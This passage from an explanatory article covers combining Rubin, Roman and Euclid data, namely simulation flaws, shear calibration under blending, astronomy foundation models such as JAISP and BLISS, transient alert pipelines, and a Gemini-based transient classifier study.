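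The team also found mistakes in the simulation. They had misread Rubin's observing database, so each simulated exposure lasted 15 seconds instead of 30, and the images were about 0.37 magnitudes shallower than intended. They had also used one version of Rubin's filter data for stars and galaxies and another for transients, which shifted the transients' brightness by up to about 0.28 magnitudes. Users can correct for the filter error, but the team cannot rerun the simulation without another large grant of computer time. Anyone unaware of these mistakes could easily attribute their effects to the software being tested.

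In the most recent joint test, Shin, Mandelbaum and colleagues used Rubin's software to perform forced photometry on OpenUniverse2024's Rubin images and newer simulated Roman images of the same galaxies, with one Roman filter as the reference for all the others. They reported the work in October 2026 in *Combining Rubin and Roman photometry and its implications for photometric redshift estimation*.

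The main warning is against ignoring the noise that neighbouring pixels share after resampling. Roman's detector pixels are 0.11 arcseconds wide and its coadd pixels 0.049, so each detector pixel covers the area of about five coadd pixels. When Shin and colleagues treated the noise in each pixel as independent, they underestimated the errors in brightness by a factor of about four. A chance deviation of one standard error would then look like four standard errors, which many scientists would take seriously.

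Even for bright galaxies, Roman's measured brightnesses scattered by 7–8% around the true values, but the errors were so similar from filter to filter that they nearly cancelled out in the colours. The colours were right on average for both Rubin and Roman. But when the team added further errors to the photometry, the redshift estimates became much worse, especially for distant galaxies. Poor calibration between the two telescopes could therefore remove much of the benefit of combining them.

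### How blending affects shear

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of blending by simulating the same galaxies twice. They placed the galaxies 18 arcseconds apart on a grid in one version, so that none overlapped, and scattered them at random in the other. They made images of both versions with the blur and depth expected from Rubin and from Euclid.

Measuring *m* precisely takes many galaxies. With a realistic shear of 1%, the galaxies' random shapes would limit the precision to 0.003 even with 100 million of them. Zhang and colleagues used a shear of about 2.8% in each of two directions, which gives the same precision with about 12 million. They also paired each image with a copy in which they turned every galaxy by 90 degrees before applying the shear. A galaxy that is long from left to right in one image is long from top to bottom in the other, so the original shapes nearly cancel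 and the shear remains.

Blending made *m* noticeably worse in the Rubin-like images but hardly changed it in the Euclid-like ones. It also reduced the number of detected galaxies by about 5% for Rubin and 2% for Euclid. These figures are probably too low, because real galaxies cluster together and the simulated ones did not.

The simulation also suggests that combining the finished catalogues would bring a fairly modest gain. Using every galaxy detected by either telescope gave the equivalent of 44 well-measured galaxies per square arcminute, 13% more than the 39 from Rubin alone. Xiangchong Li expects a gain of at least 50% from the joint processing described in the previous section. Zhang and colleagues did not test joint processing, which might do better, and the two figures may not count usable galaxies in the same way. Still, the gap is a reason to treat the 50% with caution.

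*Effects of overlapping sources on cosmic shear estimation* (Sanchez, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) predicted that, at Rubin's full ten-year depth, about 62% of the galaxies it is likely to detect will have at least 1% of the light in their pixels coming from other objects. These overlaps make shapes harder to measure, which increases the random scatter as much as losing about 18% of the galaxies would.

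They also predicted *m* for a standard method of measuring shapes, in which a program finds the galaxy model that best fits the pixels. Noise biases this method even for isolated galaxies, because the errors that random changes in the pixels cause in the fitted shape do not cancel out.

| | *m* | *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring overlaps | 0.0529 | −0.00020 |
| Including overlaps | 0.0558 | −0.00028 |

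The difference in *m* is 0.0029, almost exactly the tolerance for the whole ten-year survey. These predictions come from simulated images and probably understate the effect of blending, because Sanchez and colleagues left out galaxies that software would fail to separate from a neighbour. With or without overlaps, *m* also rose by about 0.04 between the nearest galaxies and those at around redshift 1. Rubin's team would need to know the size of that rise to within about 0.006.

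Newer methods remove most of the bias from noise, so Rubin's final shear measurements should not be 5% wrong. But Sanchez and colleagues concluded that simulations alone could not predict the standard method's bias accurately enough. That bias depends on the sizes and shapes of faint galaxies, which can easily be slightly wrong in a simulation.

Researchers are trying to make the simulated galaxies more realistic. *Euclid preparation. Refining input galaxy shape distributions for shear calibration simulations* (2026) describes a program that uses a reference sample to learn what shapes to give the galaxies. The team then measures the simulated images the same way as the reference sample to see whether the shapes match. *Diffusion-based Galaxy Simulations for the Roman High Latitude Survey* (2026) presents AI models trained on James Webb Space Telescope images to generate galaxies as Roman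 would see them, although such models can introduce errors.

### Checks on real data

A simulation includes only the faults that somebody thought to put in. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used perfectly round PSFs and no detector faults, so they expected *c* to be zero and found that it was. Troxel and colleagues based their model of Roman's detectors on laboratory measurements, so their simulation will not include any difference in how the detectors behave in space.

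Astronomers also look for signals in the real images that should not be there. A star should look like a point once the software has corrected for the PSF, so any leftover shape in stars that were not used to build the PSF model indicates a fault in that model. Gravity stretches the images of distant galaxies in a ring-like pattern around a clump of matter, with almost no stretching at 45 degrees to that pattern, so a strong 45-degree signal suggests an error.

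These tests are good at finding *c* but nearly useless for finding *m*, because multiplying zero by 1.01 still gives zero. When Rubin's dark-energy team divided up its allowance for systematic errors, it gave *c* a much smaller share than *m* because tests on the data can catch *c* more easily.

Comparing Rubin's measurements with Euclid's can help check *m*. The two telescopes observe many of the same galaxies, whose light has passed through the same matter, so both should measure the same average shear. If *m* is 0.01 for Rubin and zero for Euclid, Rubin's average will be 1% higher. If *m* is 0.01 for both, their averages will match even though both are 1% too high, so the comparison can reveal only the difference between their errors. This check also has to wait for Euclid's official shape measurements.

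Researchers usually find *m* by stretching the real images by a known amount. This avoids the problem of unrealistic galaxies, but it stretches everything equally. Two overlapping galaxies at different distances, however, have different true shears, because their light has passed through different amounts of matter. Sanchez and colleagues expect that correcting for such pairs may still require simulations.

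Astronomers can also send artificial galaxies through the same processing as the telescope's images. *Simulating Image Coaddition with the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope. IV* (2025) describes test layers for Roman that contain galaxies with a known shear. Another layer has stars that appear in only one of the telescope's passes over the field, to test how the coadds respond to transients. If astronomers put artificial galaxies into real Rubin and Roman images at matching positions, they could test the joint software on real noise and faults.

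Rubin's team also plans to hide its results from itself until the checks are finished, so that nobody stops looking for errors when the answer looks right. It wants at least two measurements of dark energy based on different observations, such as lensing and supernovae. An error in galaxy shapes would not affect supernova distances, so a change in dark energy that appeared in both measurements would be much more convincing.

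### The missing simulation of all three telescopes

In August 2026, Rau and colleagues wrote that no full simulation of Rubin, Roman and Euclid observing the same sky existed. None appears to have been released since, and the October test by Shin and colleagues covered only Rubin and Roman. Alarcon and colleagues had planned to release Euclid-like images of the OpenUniverse2024 sky in 2025.

The most detailed simulations are of Rubin and Roman, but a first trial on real images would probably start with Rubin and Euclid. Zhang and colleagues simulated Rubin and Euclid with simplified PSFs and only one filter per telescope, so their simulation cannot be used to test measurements of colours or photometric redshifts.

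Adding Euclid should be easier than starting from scratch. Alarcon and colleagues say that shared software for describing the simulated sky cut the work of matching two telescopes' simulations from years to months. Simulating a large enough area may be harder, since they warn that even 70 square degrees may be too small for some precise lensing tests. NASA funds the OpenUniverse team to develop simulation tools, but Rau and colleagues say this funding does not cover producing simulations for any survey.

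## Training AI models on the combined data

Rau and colleagues want a uniform dataset for training foundation models, as well as open AI models that can distinguish instrument faults from new objects. They do not propose using AI to run the telescopes or decide where to point them.

The request for open models responds to the number of sources Rubin will detect. Many will match nothing in any catalogue, and Rau and colleagues expect most of the unusual ones to be artefacts of the instrument or the observing conditions. If 10,000 detections looked unusual and only ten were a new kind of object, a model that rejected 99% of the artefacts and kept 90% of the new objects would leave about 100 artefacts and nine new objects. People could check that many by eye.

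A foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, often a few hundred, called an embedding. Researchers then train a much smaller network to estimate a specific property, such as a galaxy's redshift, from those numbers. This works only if the embedding contains the information needed for that estimate, which depends largely on how the foundation model was trained.

### Matching two views of the same galaxy

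In contrastive learning, the model receives pairs of views, such as a Rubin image and a Euclid image of the same galaxy. Training pulls the embeddings of a matching pair together and pushes those of different galaxies apart. It does this by reducing a number called the loss, which commonly has the form

*L*<sub>i</sub> = −ln [exp(*s*<sub>ii</sub>/*τ*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s*<sub>ij</sub>/*τ*)]

where *s*<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity between the embedding of galaxy *i*'s Rubin image and that of galaxy *j*'s Euclid image, on a scale from −1 to 1. The constant *τ* controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The fraction in square brackets is the probability that the model gives to the correct match.

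This example uses three galaxies, A, B and C, with *τ* = 0.1. The table shows how similar the Rubin image of A is to each Euclid image.

| | Euclid image of A | Euclid image of B | Euclid image of C | Probability of the correct match | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 27% | 1.32 |
| Later in training | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.003 |

Early in training, the model wrongly gives B the highest probability. A random guess among three galaxies would give a loss of 1.10, so the model does worse than chance on galaxy A. Training changes the model in small steps to reduce the average loss over many galaxies.

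Parker, Lanusse and colleagues published AstroCLIP in 2024. It used this method to match galaxy images with spectra, so it can take either as input, according to the review *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026). Also in 2024, a large collaboration released the Multimodal Universe, about 100 terabytes of images, spectra and measurements of brightness over time. It put data from many surveys into a common format and added standard tasks for comparing models. But it could match objects between surveys only where the surveys overlapped, and only to the depths they had reached.

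The main successor to AstroCLIP is *AION-1* (2025), a family of models with 300 million to 3.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Its developers convert images, spectra and single measurements into short codes, hide some of the codes and train the model to predict the hidden ones. *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (Aubourg, Avestruz and colleagues, 2026) says that it was trained on more than 200 million observations from five surveys. It performs especially well when astronomers have only a few labelled examples for a new task.

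Researchers are also building models for Euclid. Some have adapted AstroCLIP's method to images from Euclid and spectra from the DESI survey in Arizona. *EuclidFM* (2026) describes a small model that uses only the catalogued brightnesses of 90,258 Euclid sources, not images.

### Predicting one survey's image from another's

The most direct test of AI on combined Rubin and Euclid images is a model called JAISP, which Hemmati, Helou and colleagues (2026) trained to find objects and measure their positions. They presented early results in July 2026 and published the full paper, *JAISP*, in November.

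Hemmati and colleagues began with contrastive learning, but it did not work well. Most of each image is blank sky, which dominated the matching. A more basic problem was that two images could have almost the same embedding even if their galaxies were in slightly different places. The loss does not require the embedding to record exact positions, which are essential for joint processing. After several similar designs failed, they trained the model to predict pixels instead.

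JAISP uses ten images of each patch of sky, six from Rubin and four from Euclid. Training has four steps:

1. The program hides one of the ten images.
2. Separate networks process the remaining Rubin and Euclid images, each at its own pixel size, and convert them to a common grid.
3. Another network combines information from all the filters and from different parts of the patch.
4. The model predicts the hidden image, and the program compares the prediction with the real one.

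To predict the hidden image well, the model has to represent each object's position, brightness and shape. It needs no simulated images or human labels.

Very bright stars could still dominate the comparison, so the team compresses each pixel's brightness, *I*, using its noise, *σ*:

*t* = 50 asinh(*I*/50*σ*)

A pixel ten times brighter than the noise becomes 9.9, and one 5,000 times brighter becomes 265. If *d* is the difference between the predicted and real values of *t*, the loss is, apart from a scale factor and a tiny smoothing term,

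*L* = (average of *w*|*d*| over all pixels) + 0.2 × (average of *d*² over pixels with a large *w*)

The weight *w* is larger where there are objects. Without it, the model could achieve a low loss mostly by predicting blank sky.

The training images came from Rubin's preview data and Euclid's first quick release, and covered about 0.2 square degrees, roughly the area of the full Moon. Training took about eight hours on one graphics processor, and the finished model has only about nine million parameters. Hemmati and colleagues then froze the model and trained two small networks on its embeddings, one for detection and one for positions.

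To test detection, they pasted dimmed copies of real stars into other parts of the images. The "half-detection limit" in the table is the magnitude at which the model found half of these copies. A milliarcsecond is a thousandth of an arcsecond.

| | Training field | Euclid Deep Field South |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.2 square degrees | 0.02 square degrees |
| Share of Euclid's catalogued objects found, to magnitude 24.5 | 93.9% | 94.5% |
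| Half-detection limit, stars pasted into all ten images | 26.7 | 26.8 |
| Half-detection limit, stars pasted into Euclid's visible image only | 26.4 | 26.6 |
| Typical position error for faint objects | about 17 milliarcseconds | about 17 milliarcseconds |

The results for the Euclid Deep Field South are encouraging because the model was not trained on any images of that field. But the field is small, and its images came from the same cameras and software as the training images.

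Using all ten images improved the half-detection limit by 0.3 magnitudes in the training field, so the model could find stars about 24% fainter. For compact galaxies, the gain was 0.5 magnitudes. In a July talk, also called *Jaisp*, the team had reported a gain of 0.45 magnitudes for the detection test.

It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from AI. Adding the ten images together in the conventional way would also reveal fainter objects, but Hemmati and colleagues did not test that because they would first have had to match the images' blur. JAISP depends heavily on Euclid's visible image. When the team pasted objects into the Rubin images alone, the model found almost none of them. JAISP would therefore be poor at finding the faint blue galaxies that Rubin can detect and a space telescope may miss, although deeper Rubin images might help.

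For faint objects, JAISP's typical position error was 17 milliarcseconds, compared with about 45 for measurements in one Rubin filter and 16 for measurements in Euclid's visible image alone. Hemmati and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could do as well as JAISP by using Euclid's position for every filter, as forced photometry does.

Their most useful finding for joint processing may be that Rubin's and Euclid's coordinates differ by about 9 to 10 milliarcseconds in this field, even though both teams tied them to the Gaia star catalogue. In the earlier example of two galaxies 0.3 arcseconds apart, a misalignment of this size could make each measured brightness wrong by about 3 units out of the pair's total of 100. The offset also varies across the field, so a single correction cannot remove it everywhere. A conventional statistical method found the same large-scale pattern,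 so the finding does not depend on a neural network.

JAISP has a clear advantage in speed. It processes a patch 102 arcseconds wide in a fraction of a second on a graphics processor. At half a second each, the roughly 11 million patches that Rubin and Euclid share would take one processor about two months. However, Hemmati and colleagues have not yet published JAISP measurements of brightness, shape or redshift, which cosmologists need most.

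They plan to add Roman as a third set of inputs once its images overlap with the others.

### Learning from simulated skies

In simulation-based inference, a program simulates images of invented galaxies whose properties researchers already know. A neural network learns to estimate how probable each possible set of properties is for a given image. If it assigns probability *q* to the true properties, the loss is −ln *q*.

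Suppose 70% of simulated smudges of a certain kind are really two galaxies and the rest are one. A network that always answers "70% two" has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for "50%" and 0.93 for an overconfident "95%". Training therefore pushes the network towards 70%, the correct figure for the simulated sky. This is also correct for the real sky only if the simulation is realistic.

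*Simulation-Based Inference for Probabilistic Galaxy Detection and Deblending* applies this method to overlapping galaxies with a program called BLISS. BLISS divides an image into squares one arcsecond wide. One network uses the pixels in and around each square to estimate the probability that an object is centred there and the object's likely position. A second network estimates whether the object is a star or a galaxy. A third summarises each galaxy in eight numbers, which BLISS can use to draw the galaxy without its neighbours.

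Mendoza and colleagues tested BLISS on 10,000 simulated images with the depth expected from ten years of Rubin observations. In each image, they subtracted the neighbours of the central galaxy, then measured the central galaxy's brightness. They chose which neighbours to subtract in three ways, but modelled them with the same network each time. The table gives the results for the most heavily blended galaxies.

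| Neighbours subtracted | Median error in brightness |
|---|---|
| Objects in 100 possible catalogues, drawn according to the network's probabilities, with the results averaged | about 16% |
| Objects with a probability above 50% | about 160% |
| Objects found by SEP, a standard detection program | about 400% |

If a neighbour has a 40% probability, the program ignores it under a 50% cut-off and counts its light as part of the central galaxy. With 100 possible catalogues, the program subtracts the neighbour in about 40 of them. Mendoza and colleagues suggest that this likely explains why the results differ so much. BLISS and SEP were about equally good at detection overall, so most of the improvement seems to come from keeping the uncertainty instead of forcing a yes-or-no decision.

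The test was simpler than the real problem because it used one filter, one fixed PSF and randomly placed galaxies, and the test images were generated the same way as the training images. BLISS gives only one shape for each detected galaxy, without an uncertainty estimate, and allows only one object per square. Its detection probability can fall below 50% for a clearly detectable galaxy near the edge of a square.

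No space telescope images were used either. Aubourg and colleagues say researchers are testing a different program, DeepDISC, on joint Roman and Rubin data.

### Separating the instrument from the sky

A model can work well on one survey by learning the camera's peculiarities, then fail on another. *Learning What's Real* (2026) criticises AION-1 and similar models for either ignoring the effects of instruments or treating each instrument's data as a separate kind of input, without separating those effects from the physics.

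*Causal Foundation Models* (Audenaert, Muthukrishna and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model with two embeddings, one for the object and one for the instrument. Training uses a form of contrastive learning that relies on records of which star each instrument observed, so nobody has to label individual faults. It makes the object embeddings similar when two instruments observe the same star, and the instrument embeddings similar when one instrument observes two stars under the same settings.

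With limited training data, this model clearly outperformed one with a single embedding. Rau and colleagues cite the work as an example of how AI could separate instrument faults from new objects. But the main test used simulated measurements of stars' brightness over time, and tests on real data from NASA's TESS satellite were only preliminary. The tests did not involve images of galaxies, camera artefacts such as persistence, or the search for new kinds of object.

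This method would suit Rubin, Euclid and Roman because all three telescopes will observe many of the same objects. However, a real object, like a fault, may appear in only one survey. A very red galaxy may be visible only to Roman, and a supernova may have faded before another telescope observes the same place. If a model learns to treat anything seen by only one telescope as a fault, it will discard some of the most interesting objects. The training data would therefore need to include each image's filter, depth and date, so that the model could account for whether the other telescopes should have seen the object.

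### Uncertainties, unfamiliar data and invented detail

Aubourg and colleagues wrote their January 2026 white paper for Rubin's dark-energy team, which already uses machine learning widely. They recommend building a shared foundation model for Rubin cosmology, and three of them also co-wrote the 27-author proposal, so their warnings come from supporters of the approach.

A network's uncertainty estimates can be wrong. A common remedy is to train several networks from different starting points and use the spread of their answers as the uncertainty. Aubourg and colleagues consider this fairly reliable, but it takes more computing and cannot correct an error that all the networks share. For example, an early version of JAISP moved some galaxies with complicated shapes by tens of milliarcseconds. Separately trained versions moved them in the same way, so the spread between the networks would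 not have revealed the error.

Hemmati and colleagues largely fixed the problem by calculating each position from Euclid's pixels in the ordinary way and limiting how far the network could change it, usually to three times the calculated uncertainty. This reduced the number of affected galaxies about tenfold, and those that remain are faint.

Researchers can also check the uncertainties directly. If a network gives each of 1,000 galaxies a redshift range that should contain the true value 68% of the time, 680 ranges should contain it, give or take 15. If only 620 do, the ranges are too narrow. The total can be right even when the ranges are too wide for some galaxies and too narrow for others. For example, they might contain the true value for 390 of 500 bright galaxies and only 290 of 500 faint ones, which adds up to 680. Aubourg and colleagues therefore want tests that report the worst-performing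 group as well as the average.

Training data that differ from the real sky are a harder problem. Aubourg and colleagues say that most successes of simulation-based inference have been on simulated data, and that direct tests on real data are scarce. BLISS, for example, was trained on simulated images with about ten galaxies for every star, and it confidently classified many of the faintest stars as galaxies. That guess is reasonable when galaxies are so much more common, but it would be a bad one in the plane of the Milky Way, where stars outnumber galaxies.

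Mistakes in a simulation have a similar effect. OpenUniverse2024's simulated Rubin exposures are too short, so a network trained on them without a correction would overestimate the noise in real exposures. A coverage test on more images from the same simulation would not reveal the mistake.

Aubourg and colleagues reply that conventional model fitting is also biased if the model leaves out something important, although such errors are harder to diagnose in a neural network. They suggest adding artificial objects to real images and testing models on new areas of sky and other surveys. JAISP trains on real images, so it doesn't need a realistic simulation, but it still learns from images taken by particular cameras at a particular depth. Hemmati and colleagues advise users to retrain it as new data releases appear.

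Image models can also invent detail. When JAISP predicted Rubin's images in four filters from the other images, its predictions closely matched the bright pixels, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. For Euclid's visible image, the correlation was only 0.77, because the other nine images are blurrier and do not contain the finest detail. If a similar model were used to sharpen Rubin images of areas that no space telescope has observed, the results could look convincing, but some of the fine structure would be based on typical galaxies rather than the ones in the image.

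The white paper's main answer is to combine a network that has learned what galaxies look like with a conventional model of the telescope, as scarlet2 does. The program then looks for the picture *m* that gives the largest value of

−χ²(*m*)/2 + ln *p*(*m*)

The first term measures how well the picture fits the real pixels, and *p*(*m*) is the network's estimate of how common such a galaxy is. Suppose a smooth galaxy gives a χ² of 100 and one with spiral arms gives 101. The pixels favour the smooth galaxy by a factor of only 1.6, so if spirals were five times as common in the training images, the program would choose the spiral. With better data, the difference in χ² might be 20, which would favour the smooth galaxy by a factor of about 22,000 and outweigh the factor of five. This method therefore prevents the program from adding detail that contradicts the data, but it can still add detail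 too faint for the data to test.

Another safeguard is to use the network's picture only to remove neighbouring objects, then measure the galaxy from the remaining real pixels. Mendoza and colleagues did this because the pictures from BLISS had unphysical features in the galaxies' outskirts. BLISS could also get the total light of very close pairs wrong, because it models each galaxy separately without requiring their combined light to match the amount in the image.

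Finding new kinds of object may be harder still. Aubourg and colleagues warn that models which learn the normal range of data sometimes rate very strange data as normal. Standard methods of finding outliers also often work poorly on the embeddings from foundation models. Programs such as Astronomaly Protege, which use experts' judgements of some examples to guide the search for others, have produced better results. The earlier example may therefore be optimistic in assuming that a model could keep 90% of the new objects. Astronomers would struggle to measure the true percentage, because nobody has seen such objects before.

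This checking takes a lot of work. Aubourg and colleagues suggest that AI agents, which can write and run code, could do part of it. In a 2025 contest to measure cosmological quantities and their uncertainties from simulated lensing maps, a team without specialist experience used such a system to beat a team of experts. The contest organisers knew the correct answers, so the result was much easier to judge than it would be with real data.

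### The comparisons with ImageNet and AlphaFold

Rau and colleagues support their case for a training dataset with two examples. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs introduced in 2009, gave researchers a common way to train and compare image-recognition programs. AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes by training on nearly 50 years of experimental results held in one open archive. In both cases the data came before the advances in AI, and Rau and colleagues argue that astronomy still lacks an equivalent dataset.

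They have some evidence for this from astronomy itself. The Multimodal Universe dataset appeared in 2024, and AION-1, a model trained on data from it, followed a year later. Astronomers also have advantages over many other scientists, such as a standard file format and data with few privacy or commercial restrictions.

But the same evidence suggests that useful models can be trained before the surveys' data are processed jointly. AION-1 used data that the surveys had already processed separately, and JAISP used public Rubin and Euclid images. JAISP's developers did run into one of the problems the proposal describes. Euclid's quick release included near-infrared images at their original pixel size, but without the noise maps that JAISP needs, so the team had to use resampled images. Publishing complete noise maps would be much easier than reprocessing thousands of square degrees of images.

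Joint processing could still produce better training data, with more consistent colours and better-separated galaxies, but any errors it introduces could carry over to every model trained on that data. JAISP's position network, which was trained on positions measured in Euclid's visible images, was almost exactly as accurate as those positions, but no better. Nobody appears to have trained the same model on jointly and separately processed images of one field and compared the results. That experiment would show whether the extra processing is worthwhile for AI, and would need only a small area of sky.

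The analogy is also weaker for some measurements than for others. Researchers can check a model's answers against people's labels for photographs of dogs, or against experiments that reveal a protein's shape. Astronomers can similarly check redshifts against spectra. Aubourg and colleagues expect DESI's second data release to include about 18.7 million spectra in the area it shares with Rubin, although the faintest galaxies will be poorly represented. Astronomers have no known correct values for the shear of real galaxies, and a larger collection of images would not provide them.

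## Combining the alerts about changing objects

Astronomers can process stored images together years later, but an alert about a changing object is most useful within hours or days. Rubin already sends out alerts, and Roman will send its own through a separate system. Suppose a star explodes in a faint galaxy in the Euclid Deep Field South, where both telescopes will take repeated images, and Rubin photographs the supernova first.

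### From Rubin's camera to an alert

At least 20 seconds before an exposure starts, the Rubin Observatory's software notifies the computers at the SLAC laboratory in California that will process the image. *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Prompt Processing System* (Findeisen, Lim and colleagues, 2026) explains that this gives the computers time to load a template, an image made from earlier exposures of the same field in the same filter.

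The software subtracts the template from the new image. The galaxy looks the same in both, so it mostly disappears, and the supernova remains as a spot. If the two images are slightly misaligned, an ordinary star can leave a spot too. A neural network therefore gives each spot a score from 0 (an artefact) to 1 (a real source), and the software drops those below 0.5. It then looks for a known object within one arcsecond of each remaining spot. The alert contains the new measurement, any others from the previous 12 months, and small cut-outs of the new image, the template and the difference between them.

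| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
| Rubin sends the alert | Target of 60 seconds after camera readout for at least 98% of alerts |
| Candidates appear on the brokers' websites | Minutes, in February 2026 |
| Rubin adds the measurements to its database | Within 24 hours |
| Rubin gives researchers the full images | After 80 hours |

The 80-hour wait makes it impossible to quickly process a whole Rubin image, pixel by pixel, together with images from the other telescopes. For the first three days, outside astronomers have only the cut-outs, most of which are 30 pixels (six arcseconds) wide.

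Rubin Observatory issued its first 800,000 public alerts on the night of 24 February 2026. It eventually expects to issue up to seven million a night, and Findeisen and colleagues' system is designed to handle ten million. The February alerts came from a special series of observations meant to test the system at full scale, which ended two nights later. According to LSST:UK's *Newsletter 64* (2026), alert activity eased in March while the team concentrated on engineering work.

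The observatory does not appear to have published how many alerts it has sent on a typical night since the survey began on 30 June. The software can find changes only where Rubin has already taken good images to use as templates, which is one limit on the number. On 2 November, the observatory still described the template coverage as evolving on its data page.

Computing capacity is probably less of a limit. On two nights in July 2025, the system sent four million alerts in one to two hours. Reliability was a bigger problem then. For the rest of the camera's test period, the system handled only 73% of the science images and lost 22% because a copy of a database was out of date. Findeisen and colleagues say they have since made the copy more reliable and added checks.

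### False alarms

Before reliability scoring, artefacts may outnumber real sources by about ten to one, according to a June 2026 draft from Rubin Observatory. *Performance of Machine-Learned Reliability Scoring for Image Differencing* (Acero-Cuellar, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) describes the network used to filter them out. In one test, the first version accepted 94% of the solar-system objects but only 3.5% of the variable stars, because its training data included no variable stars. A later version, retrained on images labelled by volunteers, scored faint sources too low, probably because the volunteers tended to label them as artefacts.

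The version in use since 9 July 2026 was also trained on artificial sources, which reduced this problem. In a test with equal numbers of real sources and artefacts, it could keep 93% of the real sources, and 93% of everything it kept was real. In another test, with artificial sources pasted into images of the COSMOS field, both figures were 84%.

The share of accepted detections that are real depends heavily on the proportion of artefacts among the original detections. The table shows the results for 10,000 detections and a classifier that is right 93% of the time on both real detections and artefacts. The proportions of artefacts are assumed.

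| Real detections before classification | Real ones accepted | Artefacts accepted | Share of accepted detections that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,650 | 350 | 93% |
| 1 in 11 | about 845 | about 636 | 57% |
| 1 in 100 | 93 | 693 | 12% |

The middle row uses the draft's ratio of ten artefacts to one real source. In the last row, 95% of the accepted detections would be real only if the classifier accepted no more than about one artefact in 2,000.

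Astronomers can require a higher score, but they lose more real sources that way. They can also wait for a second detection, which removes cosmic-ray hits because these do not recur in the same place. Waiting is less useful against stars that leave residue every time images are subtracted. Almost 60% of the artefacts in Acero-Cuellar and colleagues' labelled data were at the positions of known stars.

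Rubin's team had an unusually large number of candidates in July 2025, when it searched for light from a possible merger of two black holes that gravitational-wave detectors had picked up. MacBride, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *The Rubin Observatory Target-of-Opportunity System in the First Year of Operations*, report about 25,000 candidates per exposure, even after the team removed the obvious artefacts. The team had borrowed templates from another camera, and the field was near the plane of the Milky Way, where the software had trouble working out exact positions. The team could not inspect so many candidates, so it looked only at those that other groups had already reported.

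### Gemini as a classifier

A general-purpose AI model can learn the same task from far fewer examples. In *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini written instructions and 15 examples from each of three ground-based surveys. Each example included a new image, an older one, an image of the difference between them and an astronomer's description. Gemini then classified 2,000 to 3,200 candidates per survey. Its accuracy averaged 93% (91.9% for ATLAS, 93.4% for MeerLICHT and 94.1% for Pan-STARRS). Bulmus, one of the two lead authors, works at Google Cloud.

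About half of the ATLAS and Pan-STARRS candidates were real, so these tests were much easier than classifying a stream of mostly artefacts. If only 1 in 100 detections were real, about 17% of those Gemini accepted would be real, even if its error rates stayed the same as on Pan-STARRS.

Specialised networks are often more than 98% accurate, but they usually give only a score. Gemini also gives a written explanation of each decision, and 12 astronomers rated its explanations for 200 MeerLICHT candidates above 4 out of 5 on average. When Gemini rated its own explanations, it tended to give lower marks to those for wrong answers. Stoppa and colleagues added some of these difficult cases to the examples, which raised the accuracy for MeerLICHT to 96.7%.

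Self-ratings can also mislead. *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a newer test of such models, includes a supernova that Gemini 2.5 Flash classified as a variable star. On a second attempt, the model expressed more confidence but gave the same wrong answer.

Stoppa and colleagues estimated that Gemini would take several seconds per candidate and could cost thousands of dollars a night for ten million alerts. At three seconds each, that many alerts would take almost a year to process one at a time, or about eight hours with 1,000 running in parallel. These estimates are probably out of date, since the team submitted the paper in December 2024. The researchers suggested screening every alert with a fast network and using a language model only for the interesting or ambiguous cases. Learning from 15 examples could be especially useful for Roman, whose team will start with few labelled images of real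 transients, but the study included no images from space.

### Brokers and the merging of alerts

If the supernova passes Rubin's checks, the alert goes to seven brokers. The alerts are large and SLAC's outgoing bandwidth is limited, so other services have to get them from a broker. A broker compares each alert with catalogues of known stars, galaxies and asteroids, then uses machine learning to estimate what the object is. An astronomer could filter the alerts to see, for example, only objects that are brighter than magnitude 21, less than six days old and already detected twice.

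The brokers developed these methods using alerts from the Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF), which sends out about 300,000 a night. One of them, Fink, has processed more than 230 million ZTF alerts and classified over half, according to *Anomaly detection in Fink. I* (2026).

Rau and colleagues cite the real-time matching of Rubin and ZTF alerts as evidence that brokers could do the same for Rubin and Roman. But most brokers plan to take in both sets of alerts without merging them, according to *Nearby Supernova Science in the Era of High Cadence, Deep Time Domain* (2026). The exceptions are ANTARES and Babamul. Babamul's software, BOOM, can also match alerts from other instruments, according to *4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper* (2026).

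Merging the alerts helps most with young supernovae. Rubin returns to most fields about every three days, while ZTF plans daily observations of the part of Rubin's area that it can see. If a supernova is bright enough for both to detect, the combined measurements would show much more precisely when it began to brighten.

Roman's alerts will be harder to merge. ZTF and Rubin both observe visible light from the ground, so a supernova should have a similar brightness in similar filters. Roman observes mostly in the near-infrared, where the same supernova can be much brighter or fainter. Roman's images may also show several objects within the one arcsecond that Rubin's software uses for matching, and a broker would have to decide which one changed. Rau and colleagues think the remaining questions are about design, and say the brokers are well placed to provide a merged stream.

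### RAPID and Roman's brightness history

Roman's alerts will come from RAPID (Roman Alerts Promptly from Image Differencing), a project at Caltech's data centre IPAC. *Identifying Gems from Roman RAPIDly* (2026) describes how it will work. Once Roman's calibrated images are available, RAPID will subtract an older image from each new one and look for sources in the result. It will give each candidate source a confidence score, so users can choose their own cut-off. Other models can then use changes in the candidates' brightness to sort them into types.

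The RAPID team expects many false candidates at first. It will train its models on simulated images, then adapt them to real images with a method that discourages them from using features that distinguish the two. Once the team has identified enough real objects, it can train the models on those directly.

For the example supernova, Rubin and Roman would each make their own template, run their own classifier and issue their own alert. A broker could be the first system to receive both alerts.

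Rau and colleagues suggest an easy first step, which is to let brokers' software automatically use the forced-photometry service that RAPID already plans for Roman's images. Each Rubin alert could then prompt a request for Roman's measurements at the same place. Suppose Rubin detects a new spot at the centre of a galaxy. The source is probably a feeding black hole if Roman's images show that the centre has been flickering for a year, but a supernova is more likely if the galaxy's brightness was steady until last week.

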